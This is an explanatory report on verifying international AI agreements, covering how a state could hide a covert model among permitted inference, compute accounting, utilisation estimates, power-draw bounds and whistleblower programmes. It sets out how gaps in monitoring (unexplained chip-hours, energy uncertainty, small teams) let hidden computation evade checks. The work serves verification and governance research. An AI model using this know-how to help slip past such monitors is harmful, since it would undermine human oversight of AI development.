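# Covert AI use hidden among permitted commercial and government AI activity

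## How permitted AI use can conceal a secret model

Covert AI use means secretly running an AI model that an agreement forbids or that its holder has not declared. Several proposed international agreements on AI would limit which models a state may build or run but leave most commercial and government use alone. Under such an agreement, a state could still secretly run a *covert model*, one more capable than the agreement allows or than the state has declared. *Permitted use*, from public chatbots to document processing in ministries, would hide the covert model because both need the same chips and data centres and often do the same kinds of task. No such agreement is in force, but researchers have worked out in some detail how states might check compliance with one. Much of the difficulty comes from the amount of lawful AI activity that any check has to sort through.

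### Inference and the parties to a check

Developers first train a model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. They then run it with the weights fixed to produce answers or actions, which is called *inference*. In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, divides inference into two stages. In the first, the chips process the whole request at once and store intermediate results in memory. In the second, they generate the reply one token at a time (a token is a fragment of text, often a word or part of one), and for every token they must read the weights and the stored results from memory. Reading the weights once can advance many replies together, so operators put many users on the same chips. For a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips serving a model with a trillion weights, Epoch AI calculated that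 adding users keeps raising total output until about 870 are on the rack at once. An inference chip therefore usually processes many users' requests together, which makes it hard for an outsider to recognise any one of them.

A *workload* is one identifiable job on AI chips, such as a batch of inference requests or a training run. The *prover* is the party under inspection. It makes a confidential *declaration* of which chips it owns and what it did with them. The *verifier* tests whether that declaration is true and complete, since a prover can accurately describe every workload it lists and still leave one out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. It assumes that the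 violator is a well-resourced state, which is a much harder opponent than a careless company. One method it discusses is compute accounting, which compares the computation the chips could have done with the computation that declared work explains. The *unexplained remainder* is the share of capacity that the declared work does not account for.

### Agreements that leave inference running

States have reasons to limit models and leave deployment alone. The most capable models pose the gravest dangers. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) name easier access to weapons of mass destruction and the loss of human control over AI. They suggest a sample rule under which future frontier models must undergo specified risk tests, with large-scale deployment on hold until developers have addressed any unmanageable risk. A translation service on an older model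 poses much less of either danger. Many people also use AI every day, and Google's Gemini app alone has passed a billion users (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). An agreement that shut down such products would probably attract few signatories. Narrow limits also require less intrusive inspection. Baker and colleagues confine their scheme to uses of thousands of AI chips over several months, so inspectors would not see smaller activity.

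A state that limits its AI activity will want evidence that its rivals are doing the same. Baker and colleagues point out that one-sided restraint could put it at a strategic disadvantage, and a rival with a covert model would gain the corresponding advantage.

Some proposals use hardware to separate training from inference. Training a large model spreads the computation over thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange enormous volumes of gradients, the corrections to the weights. Text inference sends little more than the input and output text. A cap on the bandwidth between groups of chips therefore slows training far more than inference. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, 128 chips keep their fast connections to one another, but the group's link to the outside has only enough bandwidth for inference tokens, not gradients. They think this needs only minor changes to existing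 technology, plus physical access for inspectors, and that the verifier would not have to see any of the prover's code.

The essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that the fast cables between racks carry about 400 gigabytes per second. Replacing them with ordinary cables would cut that to about 100 megabytes per second, and devices tapping the lines could limit each rack to 100 kilobytes per second. The essay bases this cap on Google's 2025 traffic of 480 trillion tokens a month, which works out to about 20 kilobytes of incoming text per second for each of the company's racks. The cap looked loose enough on that basis. It looks tighter now because Google was processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month by May 2026, nearly seven times as many as a year before, according to Fortune (2026), while the world's stock of AI chips has been growing only about threefold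 a year. States that wanted to leave deployment unrestricted would have to keep resetting the cap.

The same essay describes periodic memory wipes. The verifier has the chips fill their memory with random-looking data generated from an agreed starting value, then asks a random subset of the chips for that data at short notice. Because the data takes time to generate, a chip that answers quickly must be storing it, which leaves no room for anything else large. This erases any half-trained model in memory. The prover then reloads its declared model from an approved list and resumes inference. The author suspects that this may be impractical, since a reliable wipe would have to cover more than 99.99% of a server's memory. According to the essay, existing prototypes of measures like this would probably not slow training much, partly because a large fraction of reinforcement learning (training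 in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores) is itself inference.

A bandwidth cap does not help detect a covert model because it does not restrict which model the chips run. A group of 128 chips that can serve a permitted model can serve a forbidden one of similar size equally well, and the state may have trained the forbidden one before the agreement began. Memory wipes are somewhat more useful because they delete anything not on the approved list, but only at the moment of the wipe. Scher and Thiergart accept that future agreements may have to cover inference itself, but they call this difficult because the verifier would need to know about and monitor all inference.

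### The size of the background

"Background" can mean three different things here, and evidence drawn from one is weak evidence about the others.

The first is inference, the stream of requests and replies passing through the chips. The Google figure above works out at about 1.2 billion tokens a second. Rijo reported that traffic through the interfaces that let other companies' software call Google's models had reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute by October 2026, up 40% in three months. For China as a whole, TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) gives a June 2026 figure that comes to about 5.8 billion tokens a second. That is more than the newsletter Exponential View's estimate for all providers in the world, which Epoch AI quoted in May as about 5 billion a second. Traffic has been growing roughly tenfold a year, so a few months'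 difference in date may explain part of the gap, and the two counts may also include different things. Given such discrepancies, a verifier could not take a dependable baseline from public token counts.

Permitted chips also do work other than inference for customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing in 2025 was split roughly equally between inference and the combined work of research and training. In 2024, the research share was higher. A test that recognised customer traffic perfectly would still leave about half of such a fleet's computing to be explained by other means.

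The second background is visible data-centre activity, which includes buildings, power lines, cooling plant and deliveries of chips. Analysts measure the chips in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates these by dividing a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and multiplying by the number of chips. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of these were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. The five best-supplied frontier developers together probably had less than half of the running total. The rest served cloud customers, smaller developers, and systems that choose social media posts and advertisements, among other uses, so the permitted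 background includes much more than chatbots.

All of these quantities have since grown. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter doubles about every nine months. Its *AI chips* reports that shipments of Google's own chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone were equivalent to 2 million H100s, and that 72% of the AI computing capacity delivered since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. Epoch AI also reports that the record for the largest single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. According to its *AI data centers*, AI computing worldwide draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to the state of New York.

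Sites of that size are hard to hide, but public knowledge of them has been incomplete. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of more than 500 systems, compared its total with chip production and sales and estimated that its public data covered only 10–20% of existing capacity. Even a complete list of sites would not reveal a covert model inside a known data centre, where the building and chips are already recorded and the power consumption has a lawful explanation.

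The third background is AI-made output, meaning the text, code, images and actions that reach the outside world. A covert model is of little use unless its work eventually leads to something, such as a research result or an intrusion into a computer network, so in principle an observer might notice work too good for any declared model. The amount of permitted output makes this difficult. One indication is a December 2026 finding, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, that US adults correctly identified AI-generated images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, close to chance, compared with about 71% for images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney. Telling a secret model's work from a permitted model's is a different task from telling AI work from human work, and quite possibly a harder one, although a verifier would have better tools than the naked eye.

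### Three ways to run a covert model

A state with a covert model has to run it somewhere, and its options call for different checks.

The prover can run the covert model *in place of a declared one*. It reports that a permitted model answered a set of requests that the covert model actually answered. The declaration misstates which model ran, but the chips were busy for about as long as it implies.

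An operator can run a covert model on the same chips as its declared work. The permitted model does answer the requests in the declaration, and every line of the declaration may be accurate, but the declaration leaves out the capacity that the covert model uses.

Or it can run the model *at an undeclared site*, on chips that the verifier does not know about.

Baker and colleagues divide verification into subgoals that closely match these cases. One is to establish that declared models and outputs were generated as claimed, which is necessary to catch substitution. Another is to account for all use of known data centres, which covers work run alongside declared workloads. A third concerns hidden data centres and large, scattered collections of chips. A verifier can meet one subgoal without meeting another. If a verifier reruns a sample of declared requests and gets the recorded answers every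 time, that is good evidence against substitution, but it does not show whether a second model was running alongside. A verifier might also account for every hour of every chip and still not know which of two similarly demanding models was running.

Finding hidden sites is largely a matter of chip tracking and intelligence work. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory onward over searching for secret buildings, because the supply chain is narrow and covert data centres may be hard to find. In substitution and side-by-side use, the permitted activity itself conceals the secret model, and both remain possible after the verifier has located every chip.

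### What one per cent can hold

Even a small share of unexplained computing capacity can be large in absolute terms. As an illustration, take a prover with 2 million AI chips. For comparison, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate, and China's share of the 20 million sold by then was very roughly a tenth, or 2 million. If declared work explains 99% of the prover's capacity, the equivalent of 20,000 chips remains unexplained.

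- The unexplained 1% is equal to 20,000 chips.
- At 200 output tokens per second each, they yield 4 million tokens per second.
- An AI agent that writes 50 tokens per second takes up a quarter of a chip, so the total supports 4,000,000 ÷ 50 = 80,000 agents at the same time.

A rate of 200 tokens per second per chip is on the low side for recent hardware. Epoch AI estimated that 3.4 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens per second from a trillion-weight model, or about 150 to 5,900 per chip. The low end applies to very long requests, which agents often make. Older chips would be slower, and a covert model might be larger and slower than the one in the estimate. But even at 20 tokens per second per chip, the remainder would run 8,000 agents around the clock, and 20,000 chips is well above the thousands that Baker and colleagues count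 as large-scale use.

Holding the remainder to 1% would be difficult. Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI's fleet runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100-equivalents, a range more than 45 times as wide as the 20,000 chips in question. Outside estimates are too imprecise to account for those chips, so the verifier needs declarations and a way to test them on site.

A fixed percentage of a growing fleet can also hide more agents each year. If the fleet triples, as the world's stock did in 2025, 1% becomes 60,000 chips and 240,000 agents. Newer chips are better at inference, too. Epoch AI found that capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. At that pace, the same 1% would support about 370,000 agents after one year. To keep the hidden workforce at 80,000, a verifier would have to shrink the remainder to about 0.2%.

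### Why an accurate test can mislead

A large background of permitted workloads causes problems even for tests that seem very accurate. Suppose, again for illustration, that a prover runs 10 million workloads a day, 1,000 of them covert. The verifier's test has a *detection probability* of 99% (the chance that it flags a covert workload) and a *false alarm rate* of 0.1% (the share of permitted workloads it wrongly flags).

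| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert workloads | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Permitted workloads | 9,999 | 9,989,001 | 9,999,000 |
| All workloads | 10,989 | 9,989,011 | 10,000,000 |

Only 9% of the roughly 11,000 flags identify covert workloads. If *p* is the fraction of workloads that are covert, *d* the detection probability and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is *dp* ÷ (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). Here *p* is one in ten thousand, so the share depends mostly on whether *f* is small compared with *p*. Raising detection from 99% to 100% barely changes the share, but cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% raises it to about half.

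The number of flags is not much help either. An honest prover with the same traffic would set off about 10,000 flags a day, and a cheating one about 11,000. To tell them apart by the count alone, the verifier would have to know the false alarm rate to within about a tenth of its value, even though the mix of traffic changes from month to month. Following up each flag is also intrusive, since it may mean asking a company or a ministry to open confidential records, and nine times in ten those records would show only permitted use.

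However, a verifier does not need to catch every covert workload, because a model in steady use gives it many chances to detect the model. In this example, a test that caught one covert workload in ten and wrongly flagged one permitted workload in a million would produce about 110 flags a day, of which 100 would be correct. Applying a second test to the workloads flagged by the first can also raise the share of correct flags, provided that the two tests do not err on the same cases. Both tests may well flag an unusual but lawful workload.

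## Accounting for every chip-hour

A verifier has to match nearly all of a prover's chip use to lawful work to keep the unexplained remainder small. In July 2025 Baker, Kulp, Marks, Brundage and Heim proposed how a verifier might do this, drawing on earlier research and interviews with 18 specialists. Many of the technologies in their design still need to be built or stress-tested.

### Four claims to verify

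Organisations that own or use many AI chips would make two declarations. The declaration of ownership would list their clusters (groups of chips under one owner's control). The declaration of use would cover model weights, training data, users' requests and the replies, training code, and technical details such as utilisation. Because the declaration of use contains a developer's most valuable secrets, Baker and colleagues want the checks to run on secured computers that both sides have vetted and that release little more than the result. Ownership is less sensitive, and they point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

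The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, distinguishes between whether a state's declaration is correct and whether it is complete. Baker and colleagues started from that distinction and split each half in two to get four subgoals.

| Subgoal | What the verifier must establish | How a covert model could violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate declarations | Declared models and outputs came from the declared work | It answers requests that a permitted model supposedly answered |
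| Compliant work | The declared work obeys the agreement | The prover declares the model openly, and nobody notices that it exceeds the limit |
| No undeclared work in known clusters | Declared work accounts for all large-scale use | It runs alongside declared work |
| No hidden clusters | The verifier knows of every large cluster | It runs on chips that the verifier has never heard of |

If all four claims are true, the prover cannot have used AI chips on a large scale in breach of the agreement. Narrower rules need fewer checks. For example, to enforce a cap on the number of chips a state owns, the verifier only has to rule out hidden clusters. To enforce a ban on secretly running a stronger model, the verifier has to establish all four claims, because it must show that no such model was run anywhere.

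A scheme of this kind is about as strong as its weakest check. Suppose the chance of catching a violation is 95% for three of the subgoals and 30% for the fourth. A state that wants to run a covert model will choose the route with the 30% chance, and improving the other three checks to 99% will not help. This is only approximate, because the safest route may be too expensive, or the state may split its violation across several routes and keep each part too small to notice. To guard against splitting, Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer, such as setting each check's threshold at half the size of violation that the whole agreement is meant to catch.

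Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that as the number of chips needed for a violation falls, the search for hidden clusters will fail first. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave about a million unaccounted for. They judge that satellites can find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts and need conspicuous cooling equipment. In the one test they rely on, a program that classifies satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a shipping container. They do not rule out that an owner actively hiding a site could conceal even 100,000 H100-equivalents. They add that intelligence agencies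 may do better than open research suggests.

Technical proposals often address only some of the four subgoals. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a design for recording data-centre traffic, uses the same four subgoals but does not address hidden clusters or whether declared work is compliant. The third subgoal matters most for a covert model that shares chips with permitted services, and Baker and colleagues use compute accounting to address it.

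### Why chips are the thing to count

AI also depends on electricity, data, algorithms and skilled staff, and a verifier could in principle try to account for any of these. Baker and colleagues compare AI's inputs by how closely each is tied to large-scale AI and how much physical space it takes up. High-end chips rate highly on both. Electricity needs large installations, but it also powers everything else, so accounting for it would mean examining much activity unrelated to AI. Datasets and algorithms fit on storage devices that are easy to hide. Staff divide their time between tasks, and new people can learn the work.

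A verifier might have little evidence of research on algorithms, because some of it can be done on very few chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to work out about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size.

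Chips can also carry serial numbers. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes inspections in which the verifier picks a random sample of the declared serial numbers and asks to see those chips. If 1% of the declared chips are missing, a sample of 300 will include at least one of them about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The inspection shows only that the chips are in place, so the verifier still has to find out what they have been running.

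Chip-hours are a convenient unit for this accounting. Cloud companies already bill by them, and a verifier could count them with electricity meters on the servers' power supply, backed by cameras and tamper-evident seals. It is harder to work out how many of those hours the declared work needed. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this.

### Assuming a utilisation

The simplest method is to assume that the prover ran its declared work efficiently. The verifier counts the operations that the declared work required and calculates how long efficient chips would have needed for them:

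explained chip-hours = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × assumed utilisation)

For example, a cluster of 10,000 chips runs for 720 hours, or 30 days. Each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the prover declares work that needed 10²⁵ operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, so 10²⁵ operations is roughly enough to train a model with 100 billion active parameters on 17 trillion tokens.

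- The cluster supplied 10,000 × 720 = 7.2 million chip-hours.
- At peak speed, one chip performs 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour.
- At 40% utilisation, the declared work needs 10²⁵ ÷ (3.6 × 10¹⁸ × 0.4) = 6.94 million chip-hours, or 96.5% of the total.
- At 50% utilisation, it needs 5.56 million chip-hours, or 77%.

The declaration is the same in both cases, but the unexplained remainder grows from about 355 chips running all month to about 2,280.

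Now suppose two operators submit this declaration. The honest one used all 10,000 chips for the declared work, at 38.6% utilisation. The other reached 50% utilisation, so it needed the equivalent of only about 7,720 chips for the same work and ran a covert model on the remaining 2,280. The formula gives the same result for both because they declared the same operations and chip-hours. A verifier that assumes 50% utilisation will suspect the honest operator of hiding nearly a quarter of its capacity, while one that assumes 40% will miss most of the other operator's covert computing.

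Baker and colleagues would rather set the verifier's estimate of chip performance too high than too low, so that a prover cannot gain hidden capacity by running its chips more efficiently than expected. To protect honest operators, they would base the estimate on what similar work has achieved in practice, which is well short of the theoretical maximum. The verifier could also help operators reach the estimated level. Governments may resist this transfer of technology, but Baker and colleagues think the gains at stake are modest because developers commonly reach about 50% of the maximum in training.

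Some developers' utilisation is well below what a verifier might assume. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), training of the Beam model on recent Nvidia chips ran at a steady 21% utilisation, but delays after restarts pulled the average down to 18%. In a later phase with longer texts, the median was 13.7%. For an honest operator, the share of chip-hours explained is actual utilisation divided by assumed utilisation. A developer that averaged 18% would therefore explain 45% of its chip-hours if the verifier assumed 40%, and only 36% if it assumed 50%.

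Inference varies more, because a chip's arithmetic units often sit idle while it reads from memory to generate the next token. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) expresses this as a ratio:

utilisation ÷ share of memory bandwidth in use = operations per byte in the workload ÷ operations per byte that the chip can sustain

In its example, a model performs about 11 operations for each byte it reads, on a chip that could perform 74. Even at 80% of its memory bandwidth, the chip reaches only 12% of its peak arithmetic speed. An operator at 12% may therefore be running its hardware very well.

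Software also affects how many chip-hours a job needs. *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) reports that better serving software raised one audio model's speed from 53 to about 5,700 tokens per second on the same H100 chip, and raised utilisation from 0.096% to 9.95%. If a verifier accepted the slower speed as normal for that model, an operator with the faster software could finish its declared work in about 1% of the chip-hours the verifier allowed.

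A verifier would therefore need a separate estimate for each type of work and each type of chip. Engineers already use such estimates for planning. *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026) assumes that an H100 reaches 45% of peak when it reads a prompt and 30% when it generates a reply, and that the older A100 reaches 38% and 18%. If an honest operator's H100s only generated replies, at 30% of peak, a verifier who assumed 45% would be unable to explain a third of their chip-hours. Baker and colleagues hope that detailed modelling of workloads will reduce the uncertainty, but expect significant error to remain.

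Cloud providers could run a version of the same calculation on their customers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) has the provider multiply peak speed, utilisation, active seconds and the number of chips to get each customer's total operations, then compare the result with the chip-hours billed. If the provider can't measure utilisation directly, it could use a default value, but that brings back the same uncertainty. The method also assumes that the provider is honest, and under an agreement between states, the provider might be working with the government that the verifier is checking.

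### Estimating operations from measurements

The verifier could instead try to measure how much computation took place. It would record the chips' power draw and multiply it by an estimate of how many operations they perform per unit of energy:

total hardware operations = power × operations per unit of energy, added up over time

It would then compare that total with the amount that the declared work can explain:

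explained hardware operations = declared model operations × (hardware utilisation ÷ model utilisation)

Model utilisation counts each operation the model needs once. Hardware utilisation also counts repeats, which are common in training because recomputing an intermediate result can be more efficient than storing it and fetching it back. If measurements in the example pointed to 1.2 × 10²⁵ hardware operations, assuming a ratio of 1.2 hardware operations per needed operation would account for all of them. The strictest assumption, a ratio of 1, would account for 83%, and an honest operator that repeated a fifth of its calculations would again be under suspicion. The agreement could forbid provers from exceeding the assumed ratio, but a ban on repeats would make training considerably more expensive. The method is better suited to inference, which normally involves no repeats.

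This approach is fairer to operators with low utilisation, because a chip that is waiting performs few operations and so adds little to explain. For the same reason, it is less sensitive to a covert model that mostly generates text. If the 2,280 chips in the example ran such a model at 12% of peak speed, they would add only about 7% to the declared operations while taking up 23% of the chips. The verifier would need an estimate accurate to within a few per cent to detect the difference.

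*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that a power reading cannot by itself confirm that the declared work ran. The energy an operation uses depends on the type of arithmetic, the numbers involved, memory traffic, clock speed and temperature. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that measurements may yield only a set of possible totals, such as one if the chip was training and another if it was serving users.

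### Matching physical signatures

A workload also leaves a pattern over time in the chips' power draw and in the data that passes in and out of them. The verifier could learn the pattern that a declared workload should produce, either by running it on similar hardware under its own control or by modelling it, and then look for that pattern in the measurements:

explained chip-hours = chip-hours whose measurements match the signature of declared work that the verifier has checked

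With this method, the verifier does not have to guess how efficient the prover was. Low utilisation is acceptable as long as the pattern matches.

In an early test in November 2026, Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the electric current flowing into an AI chip for 23.4 hours while the chip idled, trained and served a model. A monitor that had learned only the declared patterns caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but at that rate, a verifier monitoring 10,000 chips would receive about 1,100 false alarms an hour. The results also depend on honest reference recordings. In Kimpson's tests, if the operator ran training during the recording, the monitor could miss hidden training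 later without raising any alarm on declared work.

Kimpson's monitor had to tell training from inference. A covert model answering requests would look much more like a permitted model doing the same, and the test doesn't show how well a monitor could tell those two apart. Baker and colleagues also raise the possibility that a prover might be able to produce the expected pattern in fewer chip-hours than it claims.

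All three methods depend on the declared work being real. A prover that could claim operations it never performed could explain away any number of chip-hours, so the methods also require checking the declared work, for example by rerunning a sample of it.

### Work that is hard to check

AI chips also run physics simulations, weather models and other programs that are not AI. If the verifier accepted a prover's claims about these programs without checking, the prover could easily hide AI chip-hours among them. Baker and colleagues suggest that the prover could move such work to ordinary processors or use neural networks for the same task, which would let the verifier check it as AI. Otherwise, the verifier could rerun short stretches of a simulation from saved states, or examine the code and the movement of data to confirm that the work is not AI. If the work is not sensitive, the verifier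 could inspect it directly. The verifier could also question implausible claims, such as an AI company reporting that it spent a billion dollars' worth of computing on weather simulations.

Another difficulty comes from customers who forbid the provider to keep their data. Some AI companies offer business customers an option under which they store no requests or replies, and a verifier cannot rerun a request that no longer exists. Baker and colleagues list several ways around this:

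- Large customers could keep their own logs and produce them on request.
- The provider could hold data for a few days only, encrypted and within the customer's own country.
- The verifier could choose a small random sample for storage from a list of hashes, without seeing the content.
- Small customers could simply assert that their use complied.

The paper estimates that storage would add about 0.01% to the cost of inference, so cost is not an obstacle. The exemption for small customers is riskier. A customer may not notice if its requests are handled by a somewhat smaller model than the declared one, which would free chip time for other uses. In the example, if exempt customers accounted for a tenth of the declared operations, the verifier would have to accept the work of about 960 chips without checking it.

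### How small a deployment can hide

The proposal sets its lower limit at thousands of chips running for months, partly to keep inspectors out of ordinary computing. By its calculation, 100 high-end gaming processors match 33 H100s, so a verifier that wanted to control tens of AI chips would have to monitor how people use consumer hardware.

The limit also reflects what the sensors can detect. Baker and colleagues say that small deployments could go undetected within the margin of error of analogue sensors, which measure physical quantities such as power. Even the favourable case in the example left about 355 chips unexplained, enough to run some 1,400 AI agents at the speeds assumed earlier. They acknowledge that a frontier model might be dangerous even without large-scale deployment. Of their six approaches, they think only security features built into the chips and taps on the connections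 between chips might reveal small uses.

In a fleet of 2 million chips, a covert model running on 5,000 of them would use 0.25% of capacity, and none of the three accounting methods has come close to that precision on mixed commercial work. The authors consider these methods best suited to the early years of an agreement, when a small undeclared share matters less.

### People who would know

Three of the six approaches rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Each can contribute to all four subgoals, and none depends on how well a verifier can estimate utilisation. Scher and Thiergart rate whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible within a year. Such measures can also expose attempts to defeat the technical checks, because someone has to tamper with the meters or falsify the records.

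Large AI projects involve many potential witnesses. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta named 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for its first Gemini models. These lists probably leave out many data-centre and supplier staff. Under the proposal, a prover would regularly send relevant employees to a building that the verifier controls. Because all of them would go, a visit would not mark anyone as an informant. Employees could read the parts of the declaration that concern their own work there and say whether those parts are accurate. Even an engineer who didn't know about a covert model might notice that a cluster's declared use was wrong.

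*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers cases from 1978 to 2020. At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, and at least two thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. Continuous wrongdoing with a known end date lasted a median of three years, which is a long time for a covert model to remain in use. The sample contains only well-known cases in which the whistleblower succeeded, most of them in the United States, so it cannot show how often insiders stay silent. It is also weak evidence about people exposing a secret programme of their own government. Beri and Baker recommend rewards, anonymity and protection, and Baker and colleagues add asylum for those who need it.

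Interviews may catch people who did not intend to report anything, since members of a group that has agreed to lie may contradict each other. Arms control offers precedents. Scher notes that inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention may interview staff at a facility, and that member states may demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state, although none has yet done so.

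Intelligence agencies can work without the prover's consent. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. But other states may be unable to check what an agency tells them, and the agency may not want to reveal how it knows. Some information is easier to share. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would use several years of chip sales records to check declared clusters, and it treats electricity data as less sensitive than most intelligence.

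All these methods become less useful as fewer people need to know. Suppose each person who knows about a covert model has an independent 1% chance of exposing it in a given year. If 300 people know, the chance that at least one exposes it that year is 95%. With 20 people it is 18%, and with five it is about 5%. Real chances would not be independent, because a state would choose loyal people and watch them, which makes exposure by a small group even less likely.

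Running a covert model in an existing data centre may need only a small group. Technicians can keep the chips working without knowing which model is on them, and the larger team that trained the model may have done so legally, before the agreement. Automation reduces the numbers further. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. Baker and colleagues think that some people would remain, including senior officials, maintenance staff and overseers of the AI systems, but they consider personnel-based methods unreliable for small deployments.

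### When the findings are ambiguous

Honest operators can fail the accounting test, so a verifier needs a way to respond to a failure without making an accusation. Baker and colleagues propose a series of steps, each more burdensome than the last.

The verifier would begin by asking for an explanation. In the example, the operator with 23% of its chip-hours unexplained might produce records of restarts or show that its service had to answer too quickly to batch requests efficiently. Arms-control treaties have used standing commissions of experts to settle such questions before they become disputes.

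If doubts remained, the verifier could investigate that cluster more closely than would be practical for every cluster, for example by rerunning a larger sample of the declared work, inspecting more chips or interviewing more staff. Similarly, when the IAEA's figures for a facility do not add up, it has the whole inventory counted again. The recount is slow and expensive, and the expense gives operators a reason to keep good records.

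The next step would be to release more information from the secured computers. A routine check might release a single yes or no, while an investigation might need several kilobytes, which is enough to leak an algorithm but far too little to leak a large model's weights. The prover's own employees could examine the disputed records first. As a last resort, the verifier's staff would read the code, which would sacrifice the confidentiality that made the declarations acceptable.

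In extreme cases, the verifier could demand that the prover switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. This would stop any covert model on known chips and every permitted service that shares them, so the economic cost could be high. The other parties could also impose part of a penalty, or a full one with some probability, without waiting for proof. Baker and colleagues include this option because a state might otherwise commit a serious violation in small pieces, each open to an innocent explanation.

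## What a power meter can and cannot show

A verifier can fit a power meter to a data centre's supply cables without trusting any chip or program the operator controls. Baker and colleagues' method of estimating operations from measurements relies on the link between energy and computation. To find out how loose that link is, Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculated in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* the most hidden computation a cheating operator could run while the reading stayed within the range an honest operator might produce.

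### The cost of an operation

Their starting point is a simple model of a chip's power draw:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

Overhead is the power that the chip draws whether or not it computes. If the energy per operation were fixed, the verifier could count the operations by subtracting the overhead from the meter reading and dividing by that energy. To find out how much the energy varies, the three researchers ran matrix multiplication, the main arithmetic of AI models, on an Nvidia A100 in 60 combinations of settings. The energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a factor of about 25. Most of the difference came from the number format, because 32-bit arithmetic uses much more circuitry than 8-bit arithmetic. The values of the numbers changed the energy by a factor of nearly two. Voltage probably adds a factor of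 about 1.5, but the researchers took this figure from device physics because they could not control the chip's clock.

One reading therefore fits many different amounts of computation. The analysis assumes, in the verifier's favor, that the meter is perfectly accurate and tamper-proof, and that the verifier has confirmed by other means that the declared work ran in its declared 16-bit format. The second assumption narrows the energy used by a declared operation to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules.

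### Deriving the bound

The chip's capacity is the most operations it could perform in the declared format during the period. Let *h* be the share of that capacity that declared work uses. The bound, β, is the largest share that hidden work could have used, given the reading. Hidden work must stay within two limits.

One limit is energy. A verifier that wants to avoid accusing honest operators must accept any total that honest work could have produced, including work at the expensive end of the range. If the declared work was in fact cheap, the operator can spend the difference on something else. The same is true of any uncertainty about overhead. This gives

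energy limit = *s* × *h* + *b*

Here *s* is the uncertainty about the energy used by one declared operation, divided by the energy used by the least energy-intensive hidden operation. It is the number of hidden operations that each declared operation can mask. The second term, *b*, is the number that uncertainty about overhead can mask, and it does not depend on how much work the operator declares.

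The other limit is room on the chip. Declared work leaves a share 1 − *h* of the chip's time free. Hidden work may use a faster number format, so the analysis multiplies the free time by γ, the ratio of the two formats' peak speeds. Hidden work must fit under both limits, so

β(*h*) = the smaller of *s* × *h* + *b* and (1 − *h*) × γ

For the A100, the measurements give:

- *s* = (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 = 2.14, because the cheapest hidden operation cost 0.51 picojoules.
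- *b* = 41.2 watts ÷ (0.51 picojoules × 312 trillion operations per second) = 0.26. The 41.2 watts is the spread between the chip's lowest and highest idle readings, with a 5% allowance for measurement error.
- γ = 2, because the chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic is twice its peak in 16-bit.

As *h* increases, the energy limit rises and the room limit falls, so β is largest where the two are equal. Setting 2.14*h* + 0.26 equal to 2 × (1 − *h*) gives *h* = 0.42 and β = 1.16.

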